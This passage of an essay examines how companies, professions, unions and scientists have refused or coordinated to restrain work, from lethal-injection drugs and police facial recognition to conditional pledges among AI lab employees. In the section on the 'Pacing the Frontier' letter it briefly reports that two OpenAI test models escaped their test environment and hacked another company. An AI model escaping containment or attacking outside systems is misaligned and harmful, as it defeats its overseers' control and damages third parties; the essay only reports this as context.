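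Few people dispute that the Pentagon could have switched to another supplier, and Judge Lin said so explicitly. The punishment went much further, and it may discourage other companies from refusing more than the lost contract did. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in business. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors. A firm that might have refused after one other firm did may now wait for three or four to refuse first.

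### Police facial recognition in June 2020

Three large technology companies once limited or ended sales of facial recognition within the same week. George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer in May 2020 had set off protests across the United States, and researchers had shown that some facial recognition systems made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. On 8 June, IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition. On 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of its system, Rekognition. The next day, Microsoft said that it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

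The order suggests a cascade, in which Amazon and then Microsoft reached their thresholds for acting because others had already acted. IBM's announcement surely made it more awkward for the other two to say nothing. But all three were also responding to the same protests, and civil rights groups had been pressing Amazon for two years, so the companies might have acted within days of each other anyway.

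The large companies that withdrew gave up very little. Microsoft said it had not been selling facial recognition to American police, and Amazon's best-known police customer was a sheriff's office in Oregon. Specialist firms such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI supplied much of the market, and they kept selling. Clearview, which matches faces against billions of photographs taken from the internet, publicly contrasted its commitment with its bigger rivals' departure. In 2023 its chief executive said American police had used it for nearly a million searches.

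If the three companies had supplied 5% of police systems, their withdrawal would have caused a lasting reduction of only 5%, even if nobody had replaced those systems. Clearview was arguably also more careless than the companies that withdrew, since it had collected people's photographs without asking.

Some of the limits have lasted. Amazon extended its halt indefinitely in 2021, although the Justice Department disclosed in 2024 that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Microsoft kept its ban and in 2024 added a similar one to the terms of its OpenAI-based cloud service. IBM's promise had looked the firmest, but in 2023 it took a contract worth about £55 million to build the British government a biometrics system that included face matching. IBM said the system was not general-purpose facial recognition. The national law Microsoft was waiting for did not come, though several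 cities passed their own bans.

### The drugs for lethal injection

Refusal works far better at a choke point, where a necessary input has so few suppliers that one who refuses is hard to replace. For example, American prisons ran short in 2010 of sodium thiopental, the anaesthetic that most states used as the first drug in a lethal injection. Its only American manufacturer, Hospira, had stopped production because of a supply problem and planned to restart in Italy. The Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none of the drug would be used in executions. Hospira could not give one, and in January 2011 it gave up making the drug.

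States switched to another sedative, pentobarbital. That July its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, began to make distributors promise not to sell it to prisons. In December the European Union restricted exports of such drugs for executions. Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, imposed similar controls in 2016. By then more than 20 drug companies had done so, and prisons could no longer openly buy any approved drug from its manufacturer for use in executions.

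The delays lasted years. South Carolina executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024, mainly because its drugs had expired and it could not buy more, although lawsuits over other methods caused part of the delay. Ohio has not executed anyone since 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, repeatedly postponed executions, warning that drug companies might stop selling the state the medicines its patients needed.

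National figures fit this account but do not prove it:

| Year | Executions in the United States |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 |
| 2016 | 20 |
| 2021 | 11 |
| 2025 | 47 |

Juries were also passing fewer death sentences during the decline, and the pandemic held down the number of executions in 2021. Much of the rise since then came from Florida, which carried out 19 executions in 2025.

States found several ways around the refusal. Some bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order. Many passed laws that kept suppliers' names secret, so a pharmacy could sell to a prison without risking a boycott. South Carolina passed such a law in May 2023 and had the drug by September. Some states changed the method of execution. Alabama first executed a prisoner with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025.

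Some substitute drugs were worse for the prisoners. In 2014 Arizona used midazolam, a weaker sedative, with a painkiller, and Joseph Wood took almost two hours to die. Campaigners against executions could count the years of delay as a success, but a few prisoners probably suffered more because better drugs were unavailable.

The drug manufacturers had advantages that an AI company selling to the Pentagon lacks. Executions brought them almost no revenue and much embarrassment. European governments supported them with export controls, whereas Anthropic's own government punished it. Doctors' professional rules against taking part also made executions harder to arrange. The drugs expired, so states could not rely on stockpiles indefinitely.

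### Choke points in AI

Building and running advanced AI takes chips, the machines that make them, data centres and, for many businesses, insurance. Some of these have few suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the commercial machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced processors. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, although Google and Amazon design their own and AMD sells an alternative. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory these chips need.

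ASML would be the hardest firm to replace if it refused. It spent decades developing its machines, which contain mirrors that only the German firm Zeiss can make. China shows how long a substitute may take. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept these machines out of China since 2019. Chinese manufacturers have since made fairly advanced chips with older equipment, at greater expense. By 2025 Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, but it had not yet produced a working chip.

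A government made that decision for national security reasons. No major supplier of chips or chip-making machines has publicly refused a customer because it thought the customer's AI was unsafe. These suppliers have strong reasons not to. Drug companies lost almost nothing when they stopped supplying drugs for executions, but AI is Nvidia's main business. Nvidia has also accepted the Pentagon's terms itself.

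Chips also keep working for years after a supplier stops selling them. Suppose a lab has a million chips and adds 100,000 a month. If its supplier refuses to sell for six months, the lab ends up with a million instead of 1.6 million. It will train its next model more slowly, but it can still run all the models it has already built.

A cloud company, which rents out computing power, can cut off a customer within a day. Amazon did this in January 2021 to Parler, a social network on which users had encouraged violence around the attack on the US Capitol. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it found another host. The cloud market is less concentrated than chip manufacturing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold a little over 60% of it, and many smaller firms compete for the rest. When Microsoft cut off the Israeli intelligence unit over mass surveillance, the Guardian's sources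 said the unit planned to move its data to Amazon. Microsoft's action is the closest thing to a safety refusal by a supplier of AI's main inputs, and the unit seems to have had another supplier ready.

Insurers have also begun to withdraw, for reasons closer to safety. In late 2025 several large American insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI from some business policies. They were worried about their own losses, because a faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once and there are too few past claims to price the risk. A hospital that cannot insure itself against an AI system's mistakes may decide not to use it.

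Many insurers compete to cover AI risks, so one insurer's refusal has little effect. Many can still end up refusing at once, because insurers often copy the same standard policy wording and buy their own cover from a few reinsurers. However, specialist insurers already sell policies for AI failures, and the largest technology companies can pay most claims themselves. Widespread refusal would therefore leave a hospital that uses an AI model more exposed than the lab that built it.

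Governments can also replace insurers. In the 1950s, private insurers would cover an American nuclear power plant for only $60 million, far less than a serious accident might cost, and companies were reluctant to build on those terms. Construction went ahead after Congress passed the 1957 Price-Anderson Act, which added up to $500 million of public money per accident and capped what the industry would have to pay.

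## When professions and unions can bind their members

When an engineer refuses alone, any willing colleague can do the work instead. A binding rule prevents some of those replacements, because the group can penalize members who break it, including those who see nothing wrong with the work. It also reduces free-riding, since every member has to refuse and none can leave it to the others.

A rule can bind members of a profession or union because some body controls who may practise, as when a medical board takes away a doctor's licence, or because a court or arbitrator will enforce a contract. A rule that rests on reputation alone binds only people who care what their colleagues think of them.

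A member who thinks only about money will obey when

*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of exposure and punishment, *L* is what the punishment would cost, and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a prison offers a doctor $20,000 to supervise an execution, and losing a professional certificate would cost the doctor $2 million in future earnings. The doctor should decline if the chance of exposure is above 1%. A heavy penalty can therefore work even if the group rarely catches anyone, but it does nothing if the work stays completely secret.

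Most people who build AI have no professional licence to lose. The American body that sets engineers' licensing exams dropped its software exam in 2019, after only 81 people took it in five sittings. Licences have more effect on professionals who use AI. In August 2025, for example, Illinois barred licensed therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions, although the rule came from legislators rather than the profession.

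### Doctors and executions

The American Medical Association has opposed doctors' participation in executions for decades. It can expel members who take part, but doctors do not need to be members to treat patients. In February 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies American anaesthesiologists, backed the same rule with a much stronger penalty. According to the board's *Capital Punishment*, an anaesthesiologist who takes part in a lethal injection no longer meets its professional standards and may lose certification.

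Certification is nearly as important to an anaesthesiologist as a licence. KHN's *Anesthesiologist Group To Decertify Physicians Who Help With Lethal Injections* reported that anaesthesiologists could not work in most hospitals without it. About half of the 35 states with executions required a doctor to be present, so it seemed that the decertification rule might stop some executions.

The rule deterred people even before the board had disciplined anyone. One anaesthesiologist who had advised prison officials on drug doses told Corrections1, "It sure will deter me." The board would have had trouble identifying violators, because states keep the identities of execution teams secret. Watching America's *Anesthesiologists Prohibited from Taking Part in Executions in the United States* counted nine executions in the first months after the rule took effect, and outsiders could not tell whether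 an anaesthesiologist had attended any of them.

Executions continued because prisons could use other doctors, nurses and paramedics instead of anaesthesiologists to insert the lines and watch the prisoner. Amnesty International USA's *Medical Ethics and Executions* predicted in 2010 that they would, because a state could stop using anaesthesiologists or change its procedure. States carried out 46 executions that year, down from 52 in 2009. The drug shortage that followed drug makers' refusals did far more to delay executions.

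In February 2006, four years before the board's rule, two anaesthesiologists who faced no such threat stopped an execution. A federal judge had told California that it could use its usual three drugs on Michael Morales only if an anaesthesiologist made sure he was unconscious. Two agreed to attend, but they withdrew hours beforehand when they learned that they might have to give him more anaesthetic if he woke. The prison could not replace them in time. California has executed nobody since, though later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium account for most of that delay. The two doctors had so much leverage because the court had ruled out the usual substitutes for an anaesthesiologist.

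States can also overrule the profession. In 2007 North Carolina's medical board, which does control licences, warned that it might discipline doctors who took an active part in executions. State law required a doctor to attend, and the prison authorities sued. In 2009 the state's supreme court ruled 4–3 for the prisons, holding that a licensing board could not punish doctors for doing what the legislature had required. A board that forbade doctors to use an AI system could lose in the same way if a legislature required hospitals to use it.

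Some ethicists who accept a doctor's right to refuse think that decertification goes too far. Medical Xpress' *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned, ethicists argue* (2011) describes an article arguing that private associations may censure or dismiss members for taking part in executions, but that a certifying body should not revoke their certification. The objection has some weight because a doctor can leave an association over a moral disagreement and keep working, while a certifying board makes doctors follow its answer to a disputed moral question in order to earn a living.

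American competition law limits professions too. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1978 and refused to consider whether it made anyone safer. Engineers who jointly refused to build dangerous AI would be in a different position, since they would not be protecting their fees, but they could not assume that a safety motive would make their refusal legal.

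### What the Hollywood writers won

Unions can bind an employer as well as their own members. In May 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, went on strike over pay, staffing and AI. According to the WGA (2023), when the strike began the studios had rejected its proposal on AI and offered a yearly meeting about new technology instead. After 148 days the studios accepted enforceable terms on AI.

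A studio may not require a writer to use AI software such as ChatGPT, but a writer may choose to use it if the studio consents. The studio must also tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.

A further term, which HR Dive summarised as meaning that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", is in practice a rule about pay and credit rather than a ban on machine-written scripts. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original screenplay and $40,000 for rewriting an existing one. It might be tempted to generate a poor draft with AI and hire a writer to repair it for $40,000. Under the agreement, the AI draft does not count as an existing script, so the studio saves nothing and the writer doesn't have to share credit with a machine.

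The writers therefore secured the right to refuse AI individually and took away one of the studios' reasons for using it, but they did not stop the studios from using it elsewhere. Good Morning America noted that the deal does not prohibit studios from training AI on writers' work. The guild only reserved the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law, which is weak protection when other companies do the training. In December 2024, after reports that technology companies had trained models on dialogue from thousands of films and shows, the guild had to urge the studios, which own the copyrights, to sue.

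The guild also has less power over its own members than it appears to. An American union may fine members who work during a strike, but not for work they do after resigning. The guild expelled two writers for working on a television series during the 2023 strike. Expelled writers can still work for the studios, because federal law bars unions from making full membership a condition of employment. Most writers stayed out for 148 days mainly because they supported the strike or did not want to be known as strike-breakers, so concern about reputation contributed substantially to winning the contract.

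A contract also expires. The WGA agreement ran until 1 May 2026, so the writers had to bargain over AI again in less than three years. American employers must generally keep most terms in place while they negotiate a new contract, which gives a union some protection if talks run late. But studios can ask for a concession on AI in return for better pay or health insurance, and a union may accept.

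Actors have since won a term that directly addresses substitution. Their 2023 film and television contract required consent and payment for digital replicas, computer-generated copies of a performer's face or voice. But a replica an actor had already consented to could still undermine a strike. For example, a video game company could record an actor in March and use the replica to generate new lines during a strike in July. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck against game companies for nearly a year over AI, and the agreement that members ratified in July 2025 lets performers suspend their consent during a strike. The agreement covers only companies that have signed it, and a studio can still create a synthetic voice that copies no particular person.

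Nurses have also begun to bargain over AI. Nearly 15,000 nurses in New York City struck in January 2026, partly to demand protection from AI, and the settlements that February included safeguards on its use. Nurses have more immediate leverage than screenwriters because hospitals have to keep treating patients. They can also usually link an unsafe AI system to their working conditions more easily than DeepMind's staff can link a military contract to theirs.

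### The boycott of a Korean university

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean research university, opened a centre for military uses of AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Local news reports described plans for AI-equipped missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wrote to the university for assurances. According to Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, Walsh waited two weeks, then proposed a boycott.

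More than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed. Fortune (2018) quotes their promise to "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They pledged not to visit the university, host its staff or join its research projects.

The boycott ended within days of the letter's planned release on 4 April. KAIST's president said the university had no intention of developing such weapons, and the signatories accepted this. Walsh told New Atlas (2018), "I'll be happy to work with KAIST in the future."

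Nobody could have sued or disciplined a signatory who kept working with KAIST. The boycott did not need such penalties, partly because joining it required little sacrifice from the researchers, few of whom depended on KAIST. The university also depended a good deal on its standing with researchers abroad, and the signatories asked for something specific that its president could grant quickly.

It is less clear how much the signatories changed. *Discover*'s headline credits the threat with ending a "killer robot" project, but Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* reports that KAIST vehemently denied ever planning one. If that was true, the university gave up only the option of starting one later. The signatories had not asked KAIST to close the centre or break with Hanwha, and they had no right to inspect its work. But with very little effort, they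 did get a public promise that they could later hold the university to.

### Scientists who refused Star Wars money

Far more scientists took part in a similar refusal in the 1980s but achieved less. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Physics Today put the proposed research budget at $26 billion over five years. In mid-1985, scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures from colleagues who promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

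The pledge spread quickly. Physics Today reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN* reports that 57% of the professors in the country's top 20 university physics departments signed. In departments like those, a physicist who took the money would have had to explain the decision to colleagues who had publicly promised not to take it.

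The pledge did not deprive SDI of scientists. Most of the money went to defence companies and national laboratories, where few people had signed, although about a dozen scientists had started a separate petition there. University researchers had already sent the programme about 3,000 funding enquiries. A rival pro-SDI group had only about 90 members, according to Sweet, but the programme did not need a majority of physicists. If 57% of a department turn down a grant, the other 43% can still apply, with less competition.

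The organisers also meant the pledge as a message. David Mermin, a physicist at Cornell, worried in Physics Today that every application for SDI money would look to Congress like a scientific endorsement. *Interface with the Public*, a teaching guide from the American Physical Society, points out that scientists who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so silently. Congress gave SDI less than Reagan asked for, but it also had budget deficits and arms control treaties to consider. The society's 1987 study probably did more than the pledge to discredit the weapons. It found that scientists would need at least another decade to learn whether lasers and particle beams would work.

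Jack Ruina, an engineer at MIT, opposed the campaign although he had deep concerns about SDI's goals. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he urged extreme caution about restraining university research and putting pressure on colleagues. Such pressure is a drawback of any rule that depends on reputation. Without it, the pledge might not have affected anyone's conduct, but a young physicist might have signed only because senior colleagues with a say in promotions had done so.

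### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some of them feared that they might accidentally create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

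1. Giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where the strain did not already have it.
2. Joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

They asked researchers only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting.

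About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and researchers would keep putting off the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines for everyone it funded.

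As far as anyone knows, researchers in open laboratories kept to the moratorium. It delayed the experiments and then added safeguards to them. The letter had no legal force, but several things made it easy to follow. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and their leaders mostly knew one another. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, so they were giving up their own experiments too. The request did not affect most biology and would last only until a meeting a few months away. Anyone who broke the moratorium would have struggled to publish the results without revealing the breach, and would soon have needed another grant.

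The NIH later used its power as a funder when it took away some grants from a University of California researcher who had tested recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without the university's approval. But it could not do this to a company that took no public money, or to a foreign government. While Soviet biologists attended Asilomar, their government was secretly starting a programme to use the new genetics in biological weapons.

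Money is the biggest difference between AI and the biology of 1974. Boyer didn't co-found Genentech, the first big genetic engineering company, until 1976, so scientists who waited in 1974 risked losing credit for a discovery but hardly any sales. A frontier lab that waits may lose customers and investors. The labs also pay for research from sales and investment, so no public funder can make caution a condition of a grant. In 2026 the American government used its power as a customer against caution, by punishing Anthropic for keeping two limits.

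The number of organisations is less of an obstacle to a moratorium than people often suppose, because there are probably fewer frontier labs now than there were laboratories that could splice genes in 1974. But many other companies, in several countries, are trying to catch up, and they can do so with published methods and rented chips. A moratorium among the frontier labs would have to be short or cover these companies too.

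How strongly a rule can be enforced is therefore a poor guide to how much it achieves. The anaesthesiologists' rule carried a severe penalty and has lasted since 2010, but it covered only one of the professions that a prison could use. Berg's group had no penalty and asked for a pause of a few months, yet it reached nearly everyone in open science who could do the experiments. The writers' contract was enforceable against every studio that signed it, but only for its term. Enforcement mostly determines whether reluctant members obey, and it doesn't affect substitutes outside the group.

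### What mathematicians have refused in 2026

By the summer of 2026 AI systems could solve major open problems in mathematics, and mathematicians had begun to organise in response. On 2 June a working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The International Mathematical Union, the profession's main international body, has endorsed it. By one count it had 2,616 signatories.

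The declaration calls on mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for errors and credit only humans as authors, but it does not ask them to stop using AI. It also calls on them to consider whether to use a company's tools at all, and to work only with outside partners who respect the declaration's values. It comes closest to refusal when it advises them to judge the ethical consequences of their own research and "if necessary withdraw from harmful work". Each mathematician decides what is harmful and when withdrawal is necessary, without promising anything to the others, so someone could sign and then train models at a frontier lab.

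On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued a statement that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In their view, solving problems is a means to understanding, and many hasty solutions could damage the community that turns new proofs into knowledge others can use.

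The medallists did not commit to any refusal, such as turning down AI companies' money, no longer checking AI-generated proofs or withholding their own work from training data. They argued that AI-conceived ideas would never become "fully alive" without willing mathematicians to develop them. That could give mathematicians leverage, but the medallists did not threaten to withhold their help. A company that mainly wants to show that its model can solve hard problems may not need much of that help, because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language.

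The statement attracted more than 7,000 signatures in a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Some leading mathematicians did not sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed that the field was in crisis but thought the statement could imply that people who do mathematics mainly for the pleasure of solving problems have the wrong attitude. He also worried that the community might become bitterly divided. If mathematicians disagree this much over a text that commits them to nothing, they would probably find a binding rule much harder to write.

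Terence Tao, one of the 25, did seem to withdraw a valuable endorsement. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier and now had mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement". Companies that use mathematics to advertise their models have reason to want such endorsements, but they can advertise a solution to a famous problem without one.

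Meanwhile mathematicians used AI more, or at least disclosed it more often. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami) reports that the share of new papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, read 152 papers posted in two fields between 14 and 18 September. He reports in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026) that 35% disclosed using AI for the mathematics itself and another 5% for language, typesetting or figures. By late November, according to Quanta Magazine, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI. The three counts covered different sets of papers, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain, but disclosure clearly increased.

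These figures would be bad news for a campaign to refuse AI, but they are partly good news for the Leiden Declaration, which asked for disclosure. They can't show how much of the rise comes from greater honesty and how much from greater use. In De Bie's sample, 56% of papers had no statement at all, and only six of the 152 included a statement that no AI was used. De Bie wrote to all these papers' authors, and several who replied promised to add a statement, so a polite email from a colleague had some effect even without a penalty.

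Publishers can impose the penalty. Springer told the editors of De Bie's journal that it would require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of the year. Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that all journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should demand detailed statements. Academics need publications to get jobs, so these requirements give publishers a form of control over entry to the profession, though a journal can't easily tell whether a statement is true.

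AI companies don't need journal publications in the same way. They can post proofs on their own websites, as OpenAI did on 6 October with a batch that included two versions of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about the space needed to turn a needle. The Leiden rule on authorship doesn't constrain these companies either. Quanta reported in November that OpenAI signs papers as a company and that Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Academic mathematicians may follow the rule to protect their reputations while the companies that prompted it continue as before.

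The mathematicians' clearest success concerned a student competition. In August, undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology announced a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would spend 40 hours using AI to work on unsolved problems. Anthropic and OpenAI had each pledged $1 million in computing credits. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about 2,000 mathematicians signed an open letter asking the organisers to suspend the event.

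Tao and a Caltech professor, Sergei Gukov, persuaded the two sides to talk. OpenAI abruptly dropped its sponsorship, and Anthropic and the organisers then agreed to part. A trading firm and a nonprofit led by Tao replaced the two companies. The students kept the 40-hour contest but changed its purpose to finding new proofs of old results, and some teams would get two more months to write up their work with mentors. The letter's signers had no power to punish anyone who took part, and about 2,000 people had applied to compete or judge. But the organisers were students who wanted the respect of the mathematicians criticising them, and they could change their plans without losing a business.

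## Promises to hold back if others do

No union or licensing board covers both an engineer at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. If one stops work, nothing obliges the other to stop too. They could make a conditional pledge to stop work, which would bind them only if enough other people made it too.

Suppose 1,000 engineers at several frontier labs work on automating AI research. An organiser writes a pledge to stop that work for three months and sets a target of 600 signatures. It would work like this:

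1. Engineers sign in private, and a law firm keeps the names secret.
2. While the total is below 600, signers go on working and owe nobody anything.
3. When the 600th engineer signs, the firm publishes all the names at once, and every signer must stop work on the agreed date.
4. If the total is still below 600 at the deadline, the pledge lapses and the firm destroys the list.

The first person to sign takes no more risk than the last, because the pledge takes effect only if at least 600 people sign. An engineer with a threshold of 400 would never join an open refusal that had stalled at five people, but can safely sign this pledge on the first day.

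The list could still leak, the employers could dismiss all 600 signers, or some signers could back out. If 250 of them keep working, the other 350 will be in a smaller refusal than they agreed to, and the engineer with a threshold of 400 will probably go back to work.

The choice of target matters too. With a target of 600, an engineer who expects 600 others to sign can leave it to them. A target of 1,000 would end this free-riding, but it would give every engineer a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has this problem. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and 30 years later it still has no legal force, because the United States, China and several others have not. (Only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century, so a pledge may influence people even before it binds them.)

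A conditional promise also requires no action if the condition is never met. An executive who offers to pause once every rival in the world has paused may be sincere, or may just be confident that the rivals will never all do so.

### Paying people to sign

People may not bother to sign a pledge that they expect to fail. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying the signers if the pledge fails. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, showed that this payment can make signing each person's best choice, whatever the others do.

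Tabarrok's later example, which Kling, in *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods*, quotes, has ten people who would each gain $100 from something that costs $800. An entrepreneur asks each of them for $80 and goes ahead only if all ten agree. If anyone declines, the entrepreneur returns the money and pays a bonus to those who agreed. With a bonus of $5, one person's choice looks like this:

| | The other nine sign | At least one other declines |
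|---|---|---|
| Sign | Gain $20 | Gain $5 |
| Decline | Gain nothing | Gain nothing |

Everyone signs, so the entrepreneur never has to pay the bonus. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports that an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas found these contracts increased the provision of public goods.

The example works only if the entrepreneur knows that all ten people value the result at more than $80. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that this requirement is the main reason such contracts would raise little money in practice. If each person has a 90% chance of valuing the result that highly, all ten will sign only 35% of the time. With 100 people, the chance that all sign is about one in 38,000. The entrepreneur would have to set a lower target, which would bring back free-riding.

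Tabarrok's entrepreneur can hold people's money until the target is met, but the organiser of a refusal cannot hold engineers' labour in advance. If a donor promised each signer $1,000 if the pledge failed to reach its target, some engineers would sign only for the chance of the money and would not refuse the work if the pledge succeeded. The organiser could ask each signer for a $5,000 deposit and return it only to those who kept their word. That would deter most insincere signers, but probably some sincere ones too.

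### Two labs that could pause or race

Companies can make conditional pledges too. Suppose labs A and B each choose to pause or race. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. A lab that pauses alone gets 0. For example, when Anthropic alone refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI signed a deal within hours. In the first version of the game, a lab that races alone gets 2, perhaps because its leaders fear what they would be building.

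| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Labs A and B each want to pause if the other does, but neither wants to pause alone. If *p* is the chance that B pauses, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. A will therefore pause only if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause. As a result, both may race even though each would prefer that both pause.

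A credible conditional pledge solves this. Each lab promises to pause on 1 March if the other has made the same promise. If lab B doesn't sign, lab A races and gets 1, as it would have anyway. If lab B does sign, both pause and get 3, and a lab that broke its word would get only 2. Neither needs to inspect the other, as long as each is sure the other sees the payoffs this way.

Now suppose that racing alone pays 4, because the winner would take most of the market.

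| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab would still like the pledge to succeed, since 3 is better than 1, but each gains by signing it and then racing in secret. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d* and the penalty is *F*, cheating stops paying when

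4 − *dF* < 3,

or when *dF* is greater than 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be more than 2. The penalty could simply be that the other lab starts racing again. If that happened as soon as the inspectors caught the cheat, it would get 1 instead of 4, and a chance of detection above one in three would be enough. But a cheat caught after six months might already have an unbeatable lead.

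Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) places the labs in the second position, a prisoner's dilemma. Some of their leaders talk as if they were in the first. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The labs may also be in different positions. If A's payoff for racing alone is 2 and B's is 4, A will keep its promise willingly but would be foolish to trust B without inspections.

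### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. The letter asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and forms of oversight that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

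The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signatories that day. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes estimates by Andrew Trask of the share of each company's staff who had signed by that evening, when the counts were slightly higher:

| Employer | Signatures in the saved copy | Estimated share of staff |
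|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | No estimate |
| Total | 1,134 | |

The shares are rough because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, and they understate the support among senior people. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. Willison (2026) reports that the total had reached 1,324 signers by early August.

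OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and that Google did not immediately respond. In Congress, Gottheimer backed the letter and called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the letter was "softpedaling". Soares argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger but thought fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded one. A pledge involves the same trade-off, but each extra demand also requires the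 signers to give something up.

The letter was a request to the government for a way to slow AI, and it did not involve withholding labour. Two signers, Jacob Coxon and Sofia Liguori, later resigned, but their resignations were not part of the letter's plan.

The letter may still have made a future pledge easier. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate. An engineer at Google now knows that hundreds of people at rival labs share the same worry, just as an anonymous poll before a strike shows workers how many others agree with them. However, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names. If they were wary of publicly signing a letter that two of the companies had endorsed, many would probably be warier of a strike.

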